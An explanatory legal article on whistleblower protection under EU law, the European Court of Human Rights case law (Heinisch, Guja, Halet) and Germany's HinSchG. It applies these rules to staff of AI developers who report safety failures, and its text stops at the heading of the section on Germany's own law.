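# Whistleblower protection law in the European Union and Germany and how it applies to AI developers

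## Before 2019: loyalty to the employer and the Heinisch case

Whistleblower protection law protects people from dismissal and other retaliation by their employer when they report wrongdoing they learned of through their work. In the European Union, its main source is Directive (EU) 2019/1937, the Whistleblowing Directive. Germany implemented the Directive late, through the Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz (HinSchG), the whistleblower protection act of 31 May 2023. Both laws protect reports about listed kinds of wrongdoing. These have included breaches of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, since 29 July 2026 under the German act and since 2 August 2026 under the Directive.

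An engineer at an AI developer, a company that builds AI models or systems, may know that a model failed a safety test, or that the company left the failure out of a document it sent to a regulator. Outsiders can hardly find this out, because the test results and the internal messages about them are on the company's own servers, so nobody with the power to act learns of the danger unless she reports it. But she owes her employer loyalty and secrecy, and she risks her job if she speaks. Until 2023, German law had no general rule for this conflict of duties, and labour courts weighed the two sides case by case.

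### Types of law and ways of reporting

An EU regulation, such as the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), applies directly in every member state, much as a national statute does. An EU directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own law by a deadline. An employee in dispute with a private company therefore relies on the national statute, in Germany the HinSchG, and generally cannot enforce the Directive itself against the company. The Directive sets only minimum standards. Member states may extend protection to further fields, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2026), the research service of the German parliament, explain in *Der persönliche und sachliche Anwendungsbereich der Whistleblower-Richtlinie und des deutschen Hinweisgeberschutzgesetzes*.

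The European Convention on Human Rights is separate from EU law. It is a treaty of the Council of Europe, which has more member states than the EU, and it has its own court in Strasbourg. Article 10 guarantees freedom of expression. Complaints to the Strasbourg court must be brought against states, so a dismissed employee must first sue her employer in the national courts. Only if she loses there can she argue in Strasbourg that those courts failed to protect her.

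An internal report goes to a superior or to a reporting office that the employer runs or commissions. An external report goes to a public authority. Public disclosure means telling the public, for example through the press. Today's statutes specify which authorities count as external channels. The older case law did not, and in the leading German cases the reports went to the public prosecutor.

The European Commission and the member states both supervise AI developers. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network agency, is the main supervisor of AI systems under the AI Act.

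### What German dismissal law expected of employees

In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights noted that Germany had no statute on whistleblowing apart from special rules for civil servants who exposed suspected corruption. Courts considered the issue only after a dismissal, and they applied general employment law. Section 626 of the Civil Code allows either side to end an employment contract without notice for a "compelling reason" (*wichtiger Grund*) if, after weighing both sides' interests, that side cannot reasonably be expected to continue until the notice period ends. For ordinary dismissals, the Unfair Dismissal Act requires a social justification, which can be based on the employee's conduct. Reporting one's employer could count as a breach of loyalty serious enough to justify dismissal without notice.

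In July 2001 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the case of an employee who had testified and handed over documents at a prosecutor's request in an investigation of his employer. The court held that an employee could not face disadvantages under civil law merely for fulfilling a citizen's duty to give evidence. It added in a side remark that even an employee who went to the prosecutor unprompted should not normally be dismissed without notice, unless the report was knowingly or frivolously false.

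The Federal Labour Court took up that remark in July 2003 and added that a criminal complaint must not be a disproportionate reaction to what the employer had done. Courts were to consider whether the complaint was justified, why the employee had filed it, and whether the employee had first raised the matter inside the company. An internal attempt was unnecessary if silence would have exposed the employee to prosecution, if the offence was serious or the employer had committed it personally, or if the employee could not expect redress. An employer who had heard of an unlawful practice and done nothing could no longer demand loyalty on that matter. Employees had to judge all this before filing a complaint, subject to later review by a court.

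### The nurse, the complaint and the leaflet

Brigitte Heinisch was a geriatric nurse at Vivantes, a health-care company majority-owned by the state of Berlin. From January 2002 she worked in a nursing home where some patients were bedridden or disoriented. That year, the health insurance funds' medical review board found serious shortcomings in daily care and attributed them to understaffing. Between January 2003 and October 2004, Heinisch and her colleagues regularly told management that they were overburdened, that care was suffering and that care records were deficient. A second inspection in November 2003 also found serious shortcomings. Heinisch fell ill repeatedly, and one medical certificate named overwork as the cause.

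On 9 November 2004, Heinisch's lawyer wrote to the management that the home could no longer guarantee basic hygiene. He asked how Vivantes intended to avoid criminal liability for itself and its staff, and warned of a criminal complaint and a public discussion. The management rejected the accusations on 22 November, the deadline he had set. On 7 December he filed a criminal complaint for aggravated fraud, arguing that Vivantes was knowingly charging for care it did not provide and pressing staff to falsify the records. The prosecutor closed the case on 5 January 2005.

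Two weeks later Vivantes gave Heinisch ordinary notice, effective 31 March, because of her repeated illness. Her friends and trade union responded with a leaflet that called the dismissal a political measure to gag employees and mentioned the criminal complaint. Vivantes first learned of the complaint when Heinisch faxed the leaflet to the home on 31 January. On 9 February it dismissed her without notice, against the works council's position, on suspicion that she had initiated the leaflet.

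The Berlin Labour Court ruled in her favour in August 2005. It attributed the leaflet to her but held that, though polemical, it had an objective basis and fell within her freedom of expression. The Berlin Labour Court of Appeal reversed this in March 2006, holding that her criminal complaint was a compelling reason for dismissing her. It considered the complaint frivolous, because a shortage of staff did not amount to fraud and Heinisch had not given details of the alleged order to falsify records. It also considered the complaint disproportionate, because she had never asked for an internal examination of the fraud allegation, had meant to put pressure on her employer, and could have waited for the result of an inspection in November 2004. The Federal Labour Court refused leave to appeal in 2007, and the Federal Constitutional Court declined her constitutional complaint without giving reasons.

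### The factors from Guja and their use in Heinisch

At the European Court of Human Rights, nobody disputed that the dismissal interfered with Heinisch's freedom of expression. The judges accepted that it had a legal basis and a legitimate aim, the protection of Vivantes's reputation and interests. They then had to decide whether the interference was "necessary in a democratic society", the Convention's test of proportionality, and used a set of factors from the court's earlier judgment in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008).

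Iacob Guja headed the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. In early 2003, days after the country's president had called on law-enforcement officers to resist political pressure, he gave a newspaper two letters that the office had received. In one of them the deputy speaker of parliament urged the Prosecutor General to get personally involved in a case against four police officers. The office dismissed Guja, and the Moldovan courts upheld the dismissal. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a breach of Article 10. Its Grand Chamber, the formation of seventeen judges that hears the most important cases, examined:

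1. whether the employee had another effective channel, with disclosure to the public as the last resort;
2. the public interest in the information;
3. whether the information was authentic, and how carefully the employee had checked it;
4. the damage to the employer;
5. the employee's good faith, including the motive;
6. the severity of the sanction.

Guja was a public official. In Heinisch the European Court of Human Rights applied the same factors to an employment contract under private law, though it accepted that the duty of loyalty may be stronger for civil servants.

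The court found that Heinisch had raised the underlying facts internally long before the complaint, even if she had not called them "fraud", and that she had reason to think further internal complaints would be useless. The inspectors' reports supported the authenticity of her allegations. The judges reasoned that a person who files a complaint in good faith cannot be expected to foresee whether the investigation will end in an indictment, and they thought fear of incriminating herself might explain why she had not given the prosecutor more detail. They accepted her good faith even assuming that she also wanted better working conditions for herself. They also counted in her favour that she had gone to the prosecutor first and that the leaflet came only after her first dismissal.

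The allegations had harmed Vivantes's business reputation. But the patients often could not speak up for themselves, and the public had a particular interest in the quality of care at a state-owned company. Dismissal without notice was the heaviest sanction in labour law and could frighten other nurses into silence. On 21 July 2011 the seven judges unanimously found a breach of Article 10.

Heinisch received 10,000 euros for non-pecuniary damage and 5,000 euros for costs. She received nothing for lost wages because the earlier notice on grounds of illness had ended her employment on 31 March 2005 anyway. The ruling did not itself set aside the Berlin appeal judgment. The Humanistische Union's *Heinisch vs. Germany* (2012) reported that the judgment now had to be reviewed in Germany.

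Heinisch had complained internally for almost two years, and official inspection reports supported her complaints, before she turned to a prosecutor. An employee who went straight to a newspaper could not count on the same result. *ECHR strengthens rights of whistleblowers*, published by the legal news service Mondaq, overstated the decision by summarising it as a rule that employers cannot dismiss employees without notice for publicly disclosing deficiencies.

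### Halet: information about lawful conduct

In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights considered the disclosure of legal conduct, whereas the conduct disclosed in Guja and Heinisch was at least arguably illegal. Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which obtained favourable tax treatment for multinational companies. In 2012, after a journalist had exposed the practice on television using documents from another PwC employee, Halet gave the same journalist fourteen tax returns and two covering letters. PwC dismissed him, and a criminal court gave him a nine-month suspended prison sentence and a fine of 1,000 euros. The appeal court upheld only the fine. It held that his documents had added nothing essential, new and previously unknown to the debate, and that the damage to PwC outweighed their contribution.

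The Grand Chamber found a breach of Article 10 by twelve votes to five. It kept the six factors but changed how several of them work. Three kinds of information can now be of public interest: information about unlawful acts, about acts that are legal but reprehensible, and about matters that cause a public controversy over whether they harm the public interest. The public interest generally weighs most for the first kind and least for the third. Information of public interest mostly concerns public bodies, but it can also concern private companies, and the interest may be international. Further information can still be valuable when a debate is already under way.

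The judges also relaxed the order in which employees must use reporting channels. If a practice is legal and part of the company's normal business, a superior cannot be expected to stop it, so an internal report would achieve nothing. The employee may then report directly outside the company, if necessary to the media. This is the most useful part of the judgment for an employee worried about an AI danger that no statute forbids.

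Other parts of the judgment make it harder for whistleblowers to win protection. Courts must now weigh all the harm a disclosure does, whereas before they weighed only the harm to the employer. In Halet's case, the Court therefore also considered the interests of PwC's clients, the public interest in professional secrecy and the fact that he had taken the documents unlawfully. The public interest in the disclosure still prevailed, but it must now outweigh more harm when an employee discloses a third party's secrets. Voorhoof (2023), in *European Court of Human Rights (Grand Chamber): Halet v. Luxembourg*, nevertheless called the judgment highly protective of whistleblowers.

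Four of the five dissenting judges criticised the third category of information as too vague. They argued that almost anything can set off a public debate, including a leader's health or a politician's bank balance, and that there are good reasons to keep such things secret. In their view, the majority had left both whistleblowers and prosecutors with difficult choices and uncertain outcomes.

### Why employees could not predict the result

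That criticism applies to the whole method. In Heinisch, the German government told the European Court of Human Rights that the domestic courts had used criteria coinciding with those of Guja. This was largely right, yet the Berlin appeal court and the Strasbourg court reached opposite results on the same facts. The Berlin judges saw Heinisch's disclosure as undue pressure on her employer, while the Strasbourg judges accepted it as a last resort. The Strasbourg judgment came almost six and a half years after she was dismissed without notice.

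Heinisch had also argued that German law was too unclear to count as a legal basis for her dismissal. The judges disagreed because, in their view, an employee could foresee that a criminal complaint against her employer might in principle lead to dismissal. This satisfied the Convention, but it is little help to someone deciding whether to report, who needs to know whether a court would uphold the dismissal.

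The LuxLeaks trials, named after the published PwC documents, show the same problem. According to the European Court of Human Rights, Luxembourg's courts acquitted Halet's former colleague of handing documents to the journalist because he met the Guja criteria, but convicted Halet for giving the same journalist documents about related practices.

Small differences in how well an employee had checked the evidence could also decide a case. Martin Franzen, a labour law professor in Munich, discusses the Strasbourg judgment in *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021) in a conference volume edited by Giesen, Junker and Rieble (2023), *Die Umsetzung der Whistleblowing-Richtlinie durch das Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz*. Gawlik, a deputy chief physician, saw in electronic records that four patients had died after the chief physician gave them morphine, and he reported suspected euthanasia. The paper files showed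 that the treatment had been justified palliative care. Gawlik was dismissed, and he lost his case because he knew the electronic records were incomplete and could have checked the paper files.

Balancing lets a court distinguish a trivial secret from one that protects third parties, and deal with situations the legislator did not foresee. But it leaves the employee with the uncertainty, because she must decide whether to disclose before she learns whether she was right.

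### German labour courts until 2023

After 2011 the German courts were guided by the European Court of Human Rights but kept their 2003 framework. According to Franzen's summary of the Federal Labour Court's case law in Giesen and colleagues, an employer could dismiss an employee who went to an outside body or the public without first seeking a remedy inside the company, unless the employee could not reasonably be expected to try that first. The courts considered the employee's motive and did not protect frivolous reports. Opening or taking files as evidence in breach of the employment contract could also justify dismissal, even if it was not a crime.

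Before 2019, an engineer at an AI developer had to report concerns to the managers who might have approved the model's release, unless she could later convince a labour court that reporting to them would have been pointless or too dangerous.

In September 2022, the German government itself described existing protection as patchy and insufficient in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen* (2022), the bill that became the HinSchG. It wrote that anyone who reported a breach of law to an outside body still ran a considerable risk because the criteria for permissible whistleblowing were so blurred. By then Germany was late in implementing the Directive, which treats internal and external reports equally and disregards the reporter's motive.

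## 2019: what the EU Whistleblowing Directive requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets conditions that a person can check before she reports. She must belong to a protected group, her information must concern a breach of certain EU laws, she must have reasonable grounds to believe it, and she must use a permitted channel. If she meets these conditions, courts do not weigh the harm to her employer. Abazi, Kafteranis and Kierans note in their *Handbook on Whistleblowing Jurisprudence* that this sets the Directive apart from the Strasbourg case law, which still exists alongside it. Under that case law, Heinisch and Halet learned whether they had been entitled to speak only after judges had weighed their interests against those of their employers.

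The Strasbourg court protects whistleblowers because they exercise their freedom of expression, while the Directive's aim, under Article 1, is to improve enforcement of EU law. According to the preamble to *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, reports give national and EU authorities information they need to detect and prosecute breaches, but fear of retaliation often keeps people silent. This aim explains why the Directive covers only breaches of EU law and why it disregards the reporter's motive.

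### Who can claim protection

Article 4 covers people in the private or public sector who acquired their information through their work. It lists employees (including civil servants), the self-employed, shareholders, members of management and supervisory boards, volunteers, trainees, and anyone who works under the supervision and direction of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. Member states may add to this list but not shorten it. At an AI developer, it covers research engineers, freelance testers and data labellers employed by a subcontractor.

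Former staff can report what they learned before they left, and applicants can report what they learned during recruitment. People can also report an organisation that does not employ them if they are or were in contact with it through their work. For example, an auditor can report a client.

Under Article 5(9), the work must be such that the person could suffer retaliation for reporting. A customer who discovers that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions has no working relationship with the developer, so the Directive does not protect her.

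The Directive also protects people and companies connected to the reporter. Colleagues and relatives are covered if they could suffer retaliation in a work-related context, for instance a husband who works for the same firm. The Directive also covers "facilitators", individuals who help the reporter to report in a work-related context and whose help should be confidential. A facilitator must be a natural person, so an advice organisation does not qualify. A company that the reporter owns or works for is protected too, which matters to a freelancer who invoices through her own firm and could lose the client's contract.

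### Which breaches count

Article 2 names ten fields of EU law:

- public procurement
- financial services and the prevention of money laundering
- product safety
- transport safety
- the environment
- radiation protection and nuclear safety
- food safety and animal welfare
- public health
- consumer protection
- privacy, personal data and the security of network and information systems

The Directive also covers breaches that harm the EU's financial interests and breaches of internal-market rules, including those on competition, state aid and certain corporate tax arrangements.

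In the ten fields, the Whistleblowing Directive covers a problem only if it falls within one of the EU acts that the annex names. For product safety, the annex names the general product safety directive of 2001, the harmonised rules for manufactured goods set out in two lists in another regulation, and rules on motor vehicles, firearms and explosives precursors. Someone who reports a dangerous product therefore needs some idea of which law her company may have broken.

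The list also goes out of date, because breaches of a new EU law do not automatically become reportable, even if the law concerns one of the ten fields. By the end of 2024, EU legislators had amended the Directive six times to add new acts, on subjects including crowdfunding, digital markets, crypto-assets and fluorinated greenhouse gases. The AI Act came under the Directive later, through one of its own provisions. Some EU laws in Part II of the annex contain their own reporting rules, which take precedence, and the Directive fills the gaps they leave.

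Article 5 defines "breach" to include both illegal acts and conduct that complies with the wording of a covered law but defeats its object or purpose. The main example is corporate tax, where Article 2 mentions arrangements meant to obtain a tax advantage contrary to the purpose of the tax rules. An accountant in Halet's position might therefore qualify for protection today, if the tax arrangements he exposed were of this kind. Unlike the Strasbourg court, however, the Directive does not protect information merely because it concerns a public controversy.

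A report can cover breaches that have already happened, breaches that are "very likely to occur" and attempts to conceal a breach. Reasonable suspicions suffice. If a manager has scheduled the sale of a machine for next week and the legally required safety assessment has not begun, an engineer can report this before the sale. A general worry that the company might break the rules some day is too vague. The Directive does not define "very likely", so cases between these two are hard to judge.

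*The EU Whistleblower Directive* (2026), by the human rights organisation Just Access, describes a Hungarian case that fell outside the list. In July 2025 Bence Szabó, a senior police cybercrime investigator, began to suspect that an intelligence agency was using an investigation into child abuse material as a cover for infiltrating the IT system of Tisza, then the main opposition party. His superiors dismissed or ignored his warnings. He went public in a video interview in March 2026, lost his job before he could resign, and became a suspect in a criminal case for abuse of office. Just Access concludes that he belonged to the protected group and had reasonable grounds for his belief, but that the Directive did not cover his report because the suspected abuse of state power was not a breach of EU law.

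Heinisch would probably have failed at the same point, because poor care and fraudulent billing are mainly matters of national law. The public interest in the information, which weighed heavily in her case in Strasbourg, does not affect whether the Directive's list covers a report.

### Reasonable grounds, whatever the motive

To be protected under Article 6(1), a reporter must have had reasonable grounds to believe, when she reported, that her information was true and that it fell within the Directive's scope. She can still be protected if she was wrong about both.

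Suppose an engineer reports that a mandatory safety check is missing from a test log, but another team had done the check and stored the result elsewhere. She is still protected if the log gave her good reason for concern at the time. The same applies if she reasonably but wrongly thought that a law was listed in the annex. This makes the long list much easier to deal with, because a lay person does not have to get the law right before she reports. But her belief must have a basis, and an employee who reports a practice she merely dislikes cannot rely on this rule.

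The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)269* (2024), a report on how member states transposed the Directive, confirms that reporters who make an honest mistake keep their protection and that their motives are irrelevant. An engineer who reports a breach because she resents her manager has the same protection as one who fears for the public. This follows from the Directive's purpose, since correct information is equally useful to an authority whatever the reporter's motive. The rule also removes a defence that employers had under the older case law and that had helped Vivantes in the Berlin appeal court.

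People who knowingly report false information are not protected, and Article 23 requires member states to penalise them and provide for compensation for the damage. People who carelessly report false information are also unprotected, but the Directive does not require penalties for them. It is unclear how much a reporter must check to have "reasonable grounds". An employer could argue that, as in Gawlik, the reporter must consult further records available to her.

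Member states decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. If someone reports anonymously and her employer later identifies her, she has the same protection as any other whistleblower who meets the conditions.

### The choice between the company and an authority

Under Article 10 of the Directive, an employee no longer has to report to her employer first and can go directly to a competent authority. According to eucrim's *Whistleblowing Directive Published*, Parliament and Council agreed on the content of the Directive in April 2019, and Parliament pushed through the free choice between internal and external reporting. Member states must encourage internal reporting where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation (Article 7), but they may not require it. An employee who skips the internal channel does not have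 to justify doing so.

Companies with 50 or more workers must set up an internal reporting channel, as must smaller ones in certain regulated fields such as financial services. The channel must be open to the company's own workers. The company can choose whether to open it to contractors, shareholders and former staff, so a freelancer's only channel may be the authority. An impartial person or department must follow up on the report and stay in touch with the person who made it.

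Each member state designates an authority to run the external channel. The channel must be independent and closed to unauthorised staff, and specially trained people must handle the reports. An authority that receives a report on a matter outside its powers must pass it securely to the responsible authority and tell the reporter. If national law allows, an authority may close a clearly minor case, but the reporter remains protected.

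| | Internal channel (Article 9) | External channel (Article 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Within seven days | Within seven days, unless the reporter does not want one or it could reveal who she is |
| Feedback | Within three months of the acknowledgement | Within three months, or six in justified cases |
| Final outcome of an investigation | No duty to communicate it | The authority communicates it under national procedures |

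If a company sends no acknowledgement, the three-month period for feedback begins when the seven-day period for acknowledgement ends. "Feedback" means information about what the recipient has done or plans to do, and why. A company can therefore meet the deadline with a letter that describes a continuing investigation, and the rule does not oblige anyone to remedy the breach within three months.

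Article 6(4) also protects people who report to an EU institution, body, office or agency, on the same conditions as those who report to a national authority. This matters for people at AI developers because it covers reports to the Commission's AI Office.

In both channels, only the staff who handle reports may know the reporter's identity or details that could reveal it. Others may learn this information only with her explicit consent, or where the law requires disclosure in an official investigation or in court and disclosure is necessary and proportionate. Before a disclosure required by law, the authority must normally warn her and explain its reasons in writing. These rules may be of limited help in a small research team, where colleagues can often guess who knew about a failed test.

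### When a person may go public

Article 15 sets stricter conditions for public disclosure. A person may go public after reporting to an authority, whether or not she first reported internally, if no appropriate action is taken within the time limit for feedback, which can be six months. An unsuccessful internal report alone is not enough.

A whistleblower may go public at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. She may also do so if reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence or because the authority is itself involved in the breach.

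An engineer who believes that her company is about to release a model that could do irreversible harm may go to a newspaper without first reporting to an authority, but only if she also reasonably believes that the release would breach a law within the scope of the Directive. If the Directive does not cover her, she can still rely on Halet, though the outcome of the balancing test is uncertain.

The Directive also allows national laws to protect disclosures to the press under separate rules on freedom of expression. According to Just Access, Hungarian law contradicts Article 15 because it does not protect whistleblowers who go to the media. On that reading, Hungarian law protected Szabó for the warnings to his superiors but not for the interview.

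### Retaliation and the burden of proof

Retaliation is any act or omission at work that is prompted by a report and causes the reporter an unjustified disadvantage. Article 19 prohibits retaliation, including threats and attempts. Its many examples include dismissal and demotion, but also less obvious measures such as a poor reference, withheld training, ostracism, the non-renewal of a temporary contract, damage to someone's reputation on social media, and referral to a psychiatrist. They also include blacklisting across an industry, which could harm an engineer more than the loss of one job in a field with few large employers, such as the development of the most capable AI models.

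Article 21(5) reverses the burden of proof. Employers rarely write down that they are dismissing someone for a report, so a ban on retaliation would achieve little if the employee had to prove the reason. The whistleblower has to establish that she made a report and then suffered a disadvantage. The court must then presume that the disadvantage was retaliation unless whoever imposed it proves that it had "duly justified grounds".

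For example, an engineer tells an authority on 2 March that her company sells a machine without the safety assessment that EU product law requires. On 20 April the company dismisses her and cites a reorganisation. She shows the court the dismissal letter and the authority's acknowledgement of her report. She does not need a witness who heard her manager complain about the report. The company then has to prove that it dismissed her because of the reorganisation. It will probably succeed if it produces a plan from January that already abolished her post and four others in the same team, and shows that it cut all five, but it will probably fail if the plan dates from late March and hers is the only post cut.

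Cases are harder when the employer had two reasons for acting. Suppose the company disliked the engineer's report, but the engineer had also missed several deadlines. Based on the wording of Article 21(5), the company might argue that the missed deadlines were justified grounds in themselves. The European Commission takes the stricter view that the employer must prove the measure was not linked to the report in any way.

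If the employer loses, Article 21(8) entitles the employee to full compensation for the damage she suffered. National courts must also be able to grant interim relief, a temporary order that applies until they decide the case. For example, a court could order the employer to keep her on the payroll. Few employees could wait without an income for as long as Heinisch's case took. But the Directive leaves the details to national law, so the value of interim relief depends on the country. Member states must also provide free and independent advice, and legal aid in certain proceedings. Financial and psychological support is optional.

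### Secrecy agreements, trade secrets and copied files

Employment contracts usually contain confidentiality duties, and an employer can threaten to sue for damages as well as dismiss the employee. Article 21(2) removes this threat. A person who reports or goes public in accordance with the Directive does not violate any restriction on disclosure, provided she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The European Commission cites loyalty clauses and non-disclosure agreements as examples of such restrictions.

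A reporter who meets the conditions may also disclose trade secrets in her report, and the disclosure is lawful under the EU's separate directive on trade secrets. If she is sued for defamation, breach of copyright or breach of data protection rules, she can rely on her report to ask a court to dismiss the claim (Article 21(7)). Authorities that receive trade secrets may use them only as needed to follow up on the report.

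The necessity condition limits what a whistleblower may hand over. If a ten-page test report reveals the breach, an engineer who sends the report to the authority is protected. If she also sends the model's entire source code, she needs a reason to think that the authority could not have recognised the breach without the code. Otherwise, ordinary trade secret law applies to the code.

Under Article 21(3), a whistleblower is not liable for acquiring or accessing the reported material unless doing so was a "self-standing criminal offence". Opening a file in breach of an internal company rule is normally not such an offence, though it could justify dismissal under the older German case law. Breaking into a colleague's account may well be one, in which case national criminal law decides.

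Under Article 24, no agreement, company policy or condition of employment, including an agreement to arbitrate future disputes, can waive or limit the rights in the Directive. A departing researcher's promise in a severance agreement never to contact a regulator would therefore have no effect on reports that the Directive covers.

Member states must penalise anyone who hinders a report, retaliates, brings vexatious proceedings against a reporter or reveals a reporter's identity (Article 23). The penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but the Directive sets no amounts. Under the Directive, people accused in a report keep the presumption of innocence, the right to be heard and the right to access their file, and the authority must keep their identity confidential while it investigates.

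### National security, classified information and legal privilege

Under Article 3, the Directive does not affect the member states' responsibility for national security, and it excludes reports on defence and security procurement unless the relevant EU acts cover them. It also does not change the rules on classified information, the professional secrecy of lawyers and doctors, the secrecy of judges' deliberations or criminal procedure. All of these exceptions also limit the immunity for breaches of confidentiality. An engineer at an AI developer with military customers can therefore be fully protected when reporting on a civilian product but have no protection for a report that contains a classified document.

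The scope of the exceptions is disputed. In its 2024 report, the European Commission found problems in about half of the member states. Some had excluded all information relating to national security or all classified information, even in fields that the Directive covers. A few had excluded whole groups of people, such as military or intelligence personnel. In the Commission's view, states must balance secrecy against the enforcement of EU law rather than simply give secrecy priority.

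Most member states had also mishandled the exception for professional secrecy. The Commission understands legal privilege as the confidentiality of communications between lawyers and their clients, and it objected to laws that went further. In Belgium, bar associations, tax advisers and the institute of company lawyers challenged the whistleblowing act over this question, and in November 2024 the Constitutional Court referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The European Company Lawyers Association (ECLA), which supported the company lawyers' institute, reported this in *Constitutional Court of Belgium puts Legal Professional Privilege for In-house Lawyers back* (2024).

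In *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Grondwettelijk Hof (Belgium)* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), the Belgian judges asked whether member states must, or at least may, exclude information that other legal professions have to keep confidential. If neither, they asked whether giving the privilege to lawyers alone violates fundamental rights. The answer matters for companies with large legal departments. If the exception covers in-house lawyers, an employer could route sensitive safety discussions through them and argue that nobody may report the contents. Otherwise, colleagues may disclose in-house lawyers' advice. Abazi and colleagues still listed the case as pending in their handbook, which covers decisions up to November 2025.

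### What the member states made of it

Member states had until 17 December 2021 to write the Directive into national law. They had two more years to require companies with 50 to 249 workers to set up internal reporting channels. Only Malta, Portugal and Sweden met the 2021 deadline. In January 2022 the Commission opened infringement proceedings against the other 24, and in March 2023 it took Czechia, Estonia, Germany, Hungary, Luxembourg and Poland to the Court of Justice.

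The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Poland in April 2024. In March 2025 it ordered the other five states to pay lump sums, and Estonia also faced a daily penalty if it still lacked a complete law (*Failure to fulfil obligations*, 2025). The lump sums came to about 39 million euros, and Germany's was the largest, according to Law360's *CJEU fines five EU Member States €39m for delayed transposition* (2025). In all six judgments, the court punished states for passing or notifying their laws too late. None dealt with a law that was in force but gave whistleblowers too little protection. Abazi and colleagues are therefore generous in reading the judgments as proof that whistleblower protection is part of the structural integrity of the EU legal order.

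The Commission's 2024 report compared the Directive with the content of the laws in the 24 member states that had declared their work complete by December 2023. All 24 had adopted the main provisions, and a large majority also protected reports in areas the Directive does not cover. Roughly half had added specific fields of national law, such as corruption or serious crime, and a few had included all breaches of EU law. But the Commission also found faults in nearly every part.

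| Rule in the Directive | Fault that the Commission found | Number of member states |
|---|---|---|
| Information on breaches (Article 5) | Law omits reasonable suspicions, likely breaches or attempts at concealment | Several |
| Acts in the annex (Article 2) | Law omits acts that the EU added later | Several |
| Irrelevance of motive (Article 6) | Law appears to take the motive into account | A few |
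| Free choice of channel (Articles 7 and 10) | Reporter must go to the employer first, or may go outside only in special circumstances | Several |
| Internal procedures (Article 9) | Errors on matters such as follow-up or deadlines | Most |
| Obtaining information (Article 21(3)) | Exemption from liability too narrow, mostly because the law omits "self-standing" | Roughly half |
| Burden of proof (Article 21(5)) | Reporter must first prove that her report was lawful, or show signs of retaliation | Several |
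| Immunity in legal proceedings (Article 21(7)) | Law excludes helpers, public disclosures or certain types of proceedings | Most |
| Penalties (Article 23) | Vague offences or fines too low to deter | Several |

Some of these faults are technical, but others remove the advantage the Directive was meant to give whistleblowers. If an employee has to report internally first, the managers responsible for a breach may learn of her report before the authority does. If she has to show signs of retaliation before the presumption applies, she must again prove her employer's motive. National courts must interpret their statutes in line with the Directive as far as the wording permits. This can fix an unclear provision but not one that plainly contradicts the Directive, at least in a dispute with a private employer.

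The report mostly gives a rough number of states with faulty laws instead of naming the states, so an employee cannot learn from it whether her own country is one of them. It also covers only the text of the laws. The Commission explained that most of them were too new for it to judge how they worked in practice.

The EU Whistleblowing Monitor reports in *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) that all 27 member states had a law by April 2026. None complied fully with the directive in its assessment, and the Commission had not yet taken enforcement action over faulty content in these laws. It also reports that EU pressure helped in Slovakia, where the government dropped its plan to abolish the national whistleblowing authority after EU enforcement and a court suspension. The Monitor belongs to a movement that campaigns for stronger protection, so its assessment is stricter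 than an official one might be, but it fits the Commission's own findings.

### Few answers from the Court of Justice

National courts can ask the Court of Justice how to interpret the Directive, and its answers bind courts in every member state. Judging by the overview in Abazi and colleagues, the Court had given no answers on the conditions for protection by the end of 2025.

The most promising reference was Himov (C-114/25). The national court asked whether a person must report both internally and externally before going public, what "no appropriate action" means and what counts as "reasonable grounds". An employee's decision depends on these terms. The Court of Justice found the reference manifestly inadmissible because the national court had supplied too little information. Čurilla (C-797/24) concerned whether a whistleblowing authority has the right to take part in court proceedings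 in support of a whistleblower. The authority withdrew its application, and in November 2025 the court declared that nothing was left to decide.

The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts in Luxembourg, ruled on a whistleblower case in September 2024. TU v European Parliament concerned a parliamentary assistant whose contract Parliament had not renewed. The court applied the EU's own staff regulations, which contain separate rules for whistleblowers in the EU institutions, so the ruling offers little guidance for private companies.

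### The Commission's evaluation

Under Article 27, the Commission had to report by 17 December 2025 on how the Directive had functioned and whether the EU should extend it to further laws. In its 2024 report, the Commission promised this evaluation for 2026 at the latest. According to Nowers and Terracol (2026), in *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*, it began collecting views in August 2025 and published a questionnaire that was open from 28 January to 22 April 2026. Nowers and Terracol work for stronger protection, but they warned of an "ugly risk of revision" because the EU could also weaken the Directive if it reopens the text.

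Several organisations submitted evidence or published their own studies. *Raising the Floor* (Devine, Feinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared each national law with 20 standards of good practice, some of which come from international norms, so a state can fall short of them without violating EU law. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, based its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* on visits to five countries. It found that national laws had clarified the rules and improved reporting channels, but that slow procedures and fear of retaliation still undermined confidence. Many of the people it consulted considered the scope too narrow, and the committee warned that limiting it to specific areas of EU law may create uncertainty and discourage reports. These findings reflect the impressions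 of people who deal with the system and do not measure how many whistleblowers suffered retaliation or how many won in court.

Official figures might help to answer that, but Article 27 requires member states to supply only the number of external reports, the resulting investigations and their outcomes, and the financial damage where they can establish it. They do not have to supply figures on retaliation. Experts from the member states met in Brussels on 27 November 2026 to discuss the figures for 2024 and 2025 and the preliminary findings of a study for the evaluation, according to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev* by Slovenia's anti-corruption commission. The evaluation was still under way, almost a year after the Directive's deadline.

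## 2021 to 2023: how Germany wrote its own law

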